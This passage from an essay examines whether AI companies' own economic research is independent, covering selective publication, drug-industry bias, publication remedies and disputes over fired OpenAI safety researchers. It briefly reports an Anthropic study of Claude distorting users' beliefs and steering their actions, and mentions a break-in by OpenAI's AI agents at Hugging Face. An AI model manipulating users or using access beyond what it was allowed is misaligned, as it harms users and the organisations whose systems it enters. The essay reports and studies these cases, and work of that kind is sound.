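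In November, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork released *Work at the Frontier*, a study of changing demand for freelancers that shared its main title with the July report. OpenAI's summary began with "shifting demand", which could cover lost work as well as new work, and then described new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) set out the figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for similar work, and hired freelancers on hourly contracts logged about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. These associations don't show that AI caused the differences, but they suggest that the bigger budgets mostly paid for more work, not higher hourly rates.

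OpenAI also made it easier for others to look for problems. In October it released downloadable figures on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which it announced in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Researchers can match these figures with employment statistics without asking the company to approve their research questions.

Overall, the 2026 publications discuss job losses more readily than the enterprise report did. But even the clearest warning, the April estimate of which jobs are at risk, describes harm that may come and does not show that particular people have already lost work because of ChatGPT.

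### What Anthropic published

In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers released two studies unflattering to the company's own product, even though Anthropic has the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to avoid embarrassing itself.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it was distorting people's beliefs or values or steering their actions. An automated system classified the conversations, as in OpenAI's ChatGPT study. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case, but Claude has so many users that even a low rate can affect many people. Some users sent personal messages Claude had written for them, then told it they regretted doing so. Users also tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, which is a problem for any company that trains its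 models on user approval.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a Python library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment covered one short task with an immediate quiz, so it doesn't show how the engineers would have fared after a year. Still, the result was worse for the company, and it came from a much better design than asking people how much time they think they saved.

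I think a sceptic would be largely right to say that publishing bad news is good for Anthropic's business. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and a paper about the risks of its own chatbot supports that image, especially when the severe cases turn out to be rare. Anthropic could also be choosing which bad news to release. But its motive doesn't make the results less useful. An employer can still use the quiz scores to decide how to train junior programmers.

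A bigger weakness in the comparison is that neither study measures jobs or wages. The studies show that a leading AI company can publish evidence against its own product and keep selling it, but they can't establish that OpenAI had similar evidence and hid it.

### Studies nobody can see

The main evidence of selective publication would be unpublished papers, and counting the published papers described above cannot reveal how many were withheld. A mostly positive record does not prove selection either, because an honest research team would publish mostly good news if AI had so far done workers more good than harm. To detect bias from the published papers alone, one would need to know what an unbiased team would have found with the same data, and only OpenAI has the data.

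The 2026 work is especially hard to interpret because of its timing. Richmond used unemployment figures from the first quarter of 2026, so he finished his study after WIRED's report, though it came out five days before Sun's essay. The critics may have been wrong and OpenAI always willing to publish such work, or the press coverage may have embarrassed it into changing course. The finished papers can't settle this, but drafts and emails from before December 2025 could.

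## Whether research inside an AI company can be independent

A company can mislead the public with papers that are all correct. Suppose its economists finish 20 equally good studies, ten finding that AI benefits workers and ten finding that it harms them. The company releases all ten favourable studies but only three of the unfavourable ones, because it has a solution ready for only three of the problems. Readers see 13 papers, 77% of them favourable, although only half of the finished studies were.

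Peer reviewers would not notice the selective release, because they judge one paper at a time. A careful reader who averaged all 13 papers would still be wrong. The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two release rates. With 100% of favourable findings and 30% of unfavourable ones released, an even split would look like ten to three. Releasing 50% and 15% would give the same false impression with fewer papers. If the company released 30% of each, readers would see three papers on either side and judge the balance correctly.

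The invented company could mislead people without anyone there intending to. A manager could have a sensible reason for each of the seven delays and never consider their combined effect.

### What happened with drugs

Medical researchers have measured how much company funding can bias published research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

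The sponsored studies scored as well as the others on standard quality checks of how patients were assigned to treatments and followed up, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry bias existed and that the usual checks could not explain it. Companies may also sponsor trials of products they already expect to work, which would raise the trials' success rate even if no results were suppressed.

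These ratios don't apply directly to OpenAI. Drug companies generally have to list their trials on public registers, and regulators examine the evidence before a drug goes on sale. Other scientists can test the same drug on their own patients. OpenAI's economists face no such register or regulator, and nobody else can repeat a study of ChatGPT's logs without the company's help. But a failed trial can end a drug's development, whereas OpenAI is unlikely to lose many subscriptions over a paper on bookkeepers' wages, so its temptation to influence research is more political than commercial.

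### Staying or leaving

An economist who stays at OpenAI keeps access to data that no university has and can influence decisions that the public never hears about. If she shows product managers that ChatGPT gives poor career advice, they might fix it within weeks, whether or not she publishes. Brundage recommended working at OpenAI to most people even as he resigned. He argued that regulation settles few of the important decisions about advanced AI, so the people inside the companies matter a great deal.

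OpenAI also has a fair case, since it pays for the research and, like any employer, may choose what to study. It must also protect its users' privacy, and people who told ChatGPT about their debts or marriages did not expect those details to appear in an economics paper. Some review before publication is therefore necessary. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold a table showing how many accountants use ChatGPT, because such a table identifies nobody.

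A researcher who stays gives up some control and some credibility. Her name appears on the papers that the company releases, and she may be unable to discuss the ones it doesn't. Outsiders may discount both her reassuring findings and her warnings because of her employer. Brundage wrote that claims about how fast AI is improving "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He also described a bias that no publication rule could remove. It is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had affected his own analysis.

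A researcher who leaves can publish more freely but loses access to the company's data. Brundage expected to lose some inside information but thought enough was public to support his policy arguments. The loss would be a bigger problem for a labour economist. OpenAI gives outside researchers credits to run its public models, which lets them test the models' abilities but doesn't show them how a billion people use the models. Cunningham's move to METR may have made sense partly because outsiders can measure a model's abilities much more easily than its effect on employment.

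Researchers outside AI companies also have biases. Brundage thought that both academic and commercial incentives skewed existing work on AI progress. Young professors need striking results, and a finding that AI has changed little so far is not very striking.

If the researchers most troubled by the limits on their research leave, those who remain will argue less with the reviewers. The team's papers could become more favorable to the company without anyone blocking a draft.

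### Would another company behave differently?

Saunders puts less weight on individuals. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is rational for any large AI company with a lot at stake in federal policy. He writes that officials and investors reward a company for bringing them a tidy proposal but lecture it about being unhelpful if it brings an ambiguous finding. He quotes Steven Adler's remark to Sun: "Unless we change their incentives, we shouldn't be surprised when companies cut corners". Adler was talking about competition in AI generally, but his point applies here too. If Saunders is right, replacing Lehane would achieve little, because his successor would face the same pressures.

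Anthropic's unflattering studies are the obvious counterexample. Saunders thinks the difference between the companies is real, but he notes that Anthropic built its brand partly on publishing bad results, so incentives could explain its behaviour too. A theory that can explain both publishing bad news and withholding it is hard to test and doesn't help much in predicting what a third company will do.

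The theory also has to explain why OpenAI would have changed, since the company already had a product to sell in 2023, when it published the paper suggesting that AI could speed up about half of all tasks. The political stakes may have risen by 2025, or the new managers may have mattered. Saunders does not excuse Lehane, and he doesn't need to, because a person can still be responsible for a decision that incentives made likely.

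### Four remedies

The simplest change would be to move the economists out of global affairs, if OpenAI has not already done so. An executive whose job is to win political arguments would then no longer supervise the people producing the evidence. But their new boss would still work for OpenAI, and a finance chief might worry just as much about bad press before a share sale. The economists would also work less closely with the people who write the company's policy proposals, and might have less influence on those proposals.

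A written publication policy would do more if it had the right terms. OpenAI already had rules when Brundage left, so having a policy is not enough. A good policy would list the permitted reasons for stopping a paper, such as a privacy breach or a factual error, and exclude embarrassment. It would name the person who decides and set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the authors could publish. Managers could still prevent awkward studies by never approving them in the first place.

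The policy could also let economists publish under their own names without speaking for the company, as central banks routinely do with staff working papers. OpenAI already does something similar with essays. In *The future of the firm*, an essay on OpenAI's website about how AI may change companies, Asirvatham and Mokski state that the views are theirs and not those of OpenAI or their colleagues. OpenAI can distance itself more easily from an essay than from a study of its own data, but the same disclaimer on a study would give it less reason to treat each finding as an official statement.

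Registering studies before anyone knows the results would let readers see which ones were never published. In the invented example, the register would list 20 studies, but only 13 would have appeared as papers. The true share of favourable results would be 85% (17 out of 20) if all seven missing studies were favourable and 50% (ten out of 20) if none were, so readers would know not to rely on the 77% from the published papers.

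Registration suits drug trials better than research on usage logs. A drug company registers a trial before patients take the drug. OpenAI's logs already exist, so a researcher could look at them before deciding what to register. Useful work with logs is also often exploratory, and a strict registration rule might discourage it. Registration would also miss studies that managers reject at the idea stage.

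Evidence from medicine suggests that openness about methods may do only a modest amount to make company research independent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 359 had a full protocol (a detailed plan) available. Results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of the trials with a full protocol and 84.0% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Data were available to others for only five of the 409. The high percentages do not measure bias by themselves, because these were heavily cited trials and successful drugs may attract more citations, but they do suggest that companies can publish their plans and still report mostly favourable results.

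The remaining remedy is to give outside researchers the data and a guaranteed right to publish. OpenAI could have a fixed period to check for private information and mistakes, but no power to stop the paper. This would directly address the suppression of finished work. But the company could still choose agreeable questions or researchers, and a professor who hoped to get more data later might soften her conclusions without being asked.

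### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI set up its Economic Research Exchange in June to produce "credible, independent evidence" from outside researchers (OpenAI, 2026). The exchange meets part of the standard for independence.

OpenAI picks the projects. It tells applicants on its application form that it may invite them to talk further if their proposals match its current research priorities, and it asks what they expect to publish. Those priorities are fairly broad, though, and include whether AI concentrates markets, makes firms dependent on platforms and weakens their bargaining power. These are awkward subjects for a company that sells a platform. OpenAI also favours applicants with a record of publishing in their field, and established academics have reputations to protect.

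OpenAI also holds the data. Researchers work under a non-disclosure agreement and never see conversations. They or their assistants must do the analysis without relying on OpenAI's economists, which is good for independence. But they have to share intermediate findings with the company, so OpenAI can learn of an unwelcome result well before a draft exists.

OpenAI referred to "review processes" in its June announcement without defining them. In its request for proposals, it said it would coordinate publication with the researchers to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal conditions. "Appropriate context" could mean adding a sentence to explain that ChatGPT users are not typical workers, or waiting until OpenAI has a policy proposal to publish alongside the finding.

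Two other details in the request could allow unwelcome results to stay private. OpenAI asked applicants to describe their expected contribution to "approved public communication". It also requires at least one written output, but this can be a memo, so a researcher could meet the requirement without publishing anything.

In its request for the Exchange, OpenAI neither claims a veto nor guarantees a right to publish. It said that any binding obligations would come from a separate written agreement with each researcher. The terms of those agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can stop a paper. OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* (2026) includes among its selection criteria whether a project can produce results that people will trust, even if they make AI companies look bad. The request for the Exchange has no such criterion.

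The three economists in residence, Annie Liang, Avinash Collis and Prasanna Tambe, belong to OpenAI's own team but, according to OpenAI, "lead their own work". They have university posts, so they would lose less than a full-time employee by leaving over a dispute. But OpenAI has not said whether their papers go through the same review as those of its staff, or whether they could publish over its objections.

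### Talking to outsiders

In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the same question of who decides what the public learns, although it concerned confidential information and outside evaluators, not economics. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, to which she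 had once had access for work. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Constantin noted in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that the company had reportedly found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. That could be true even if OpenAI was right about all three, because it has not explained publicly what they did.

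The law would probably not protect an economist who leaked a shelved study. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who said existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. An economist who took her study to a government office might be no safer, because a company that declines to publish research is not obviously breaking any law.
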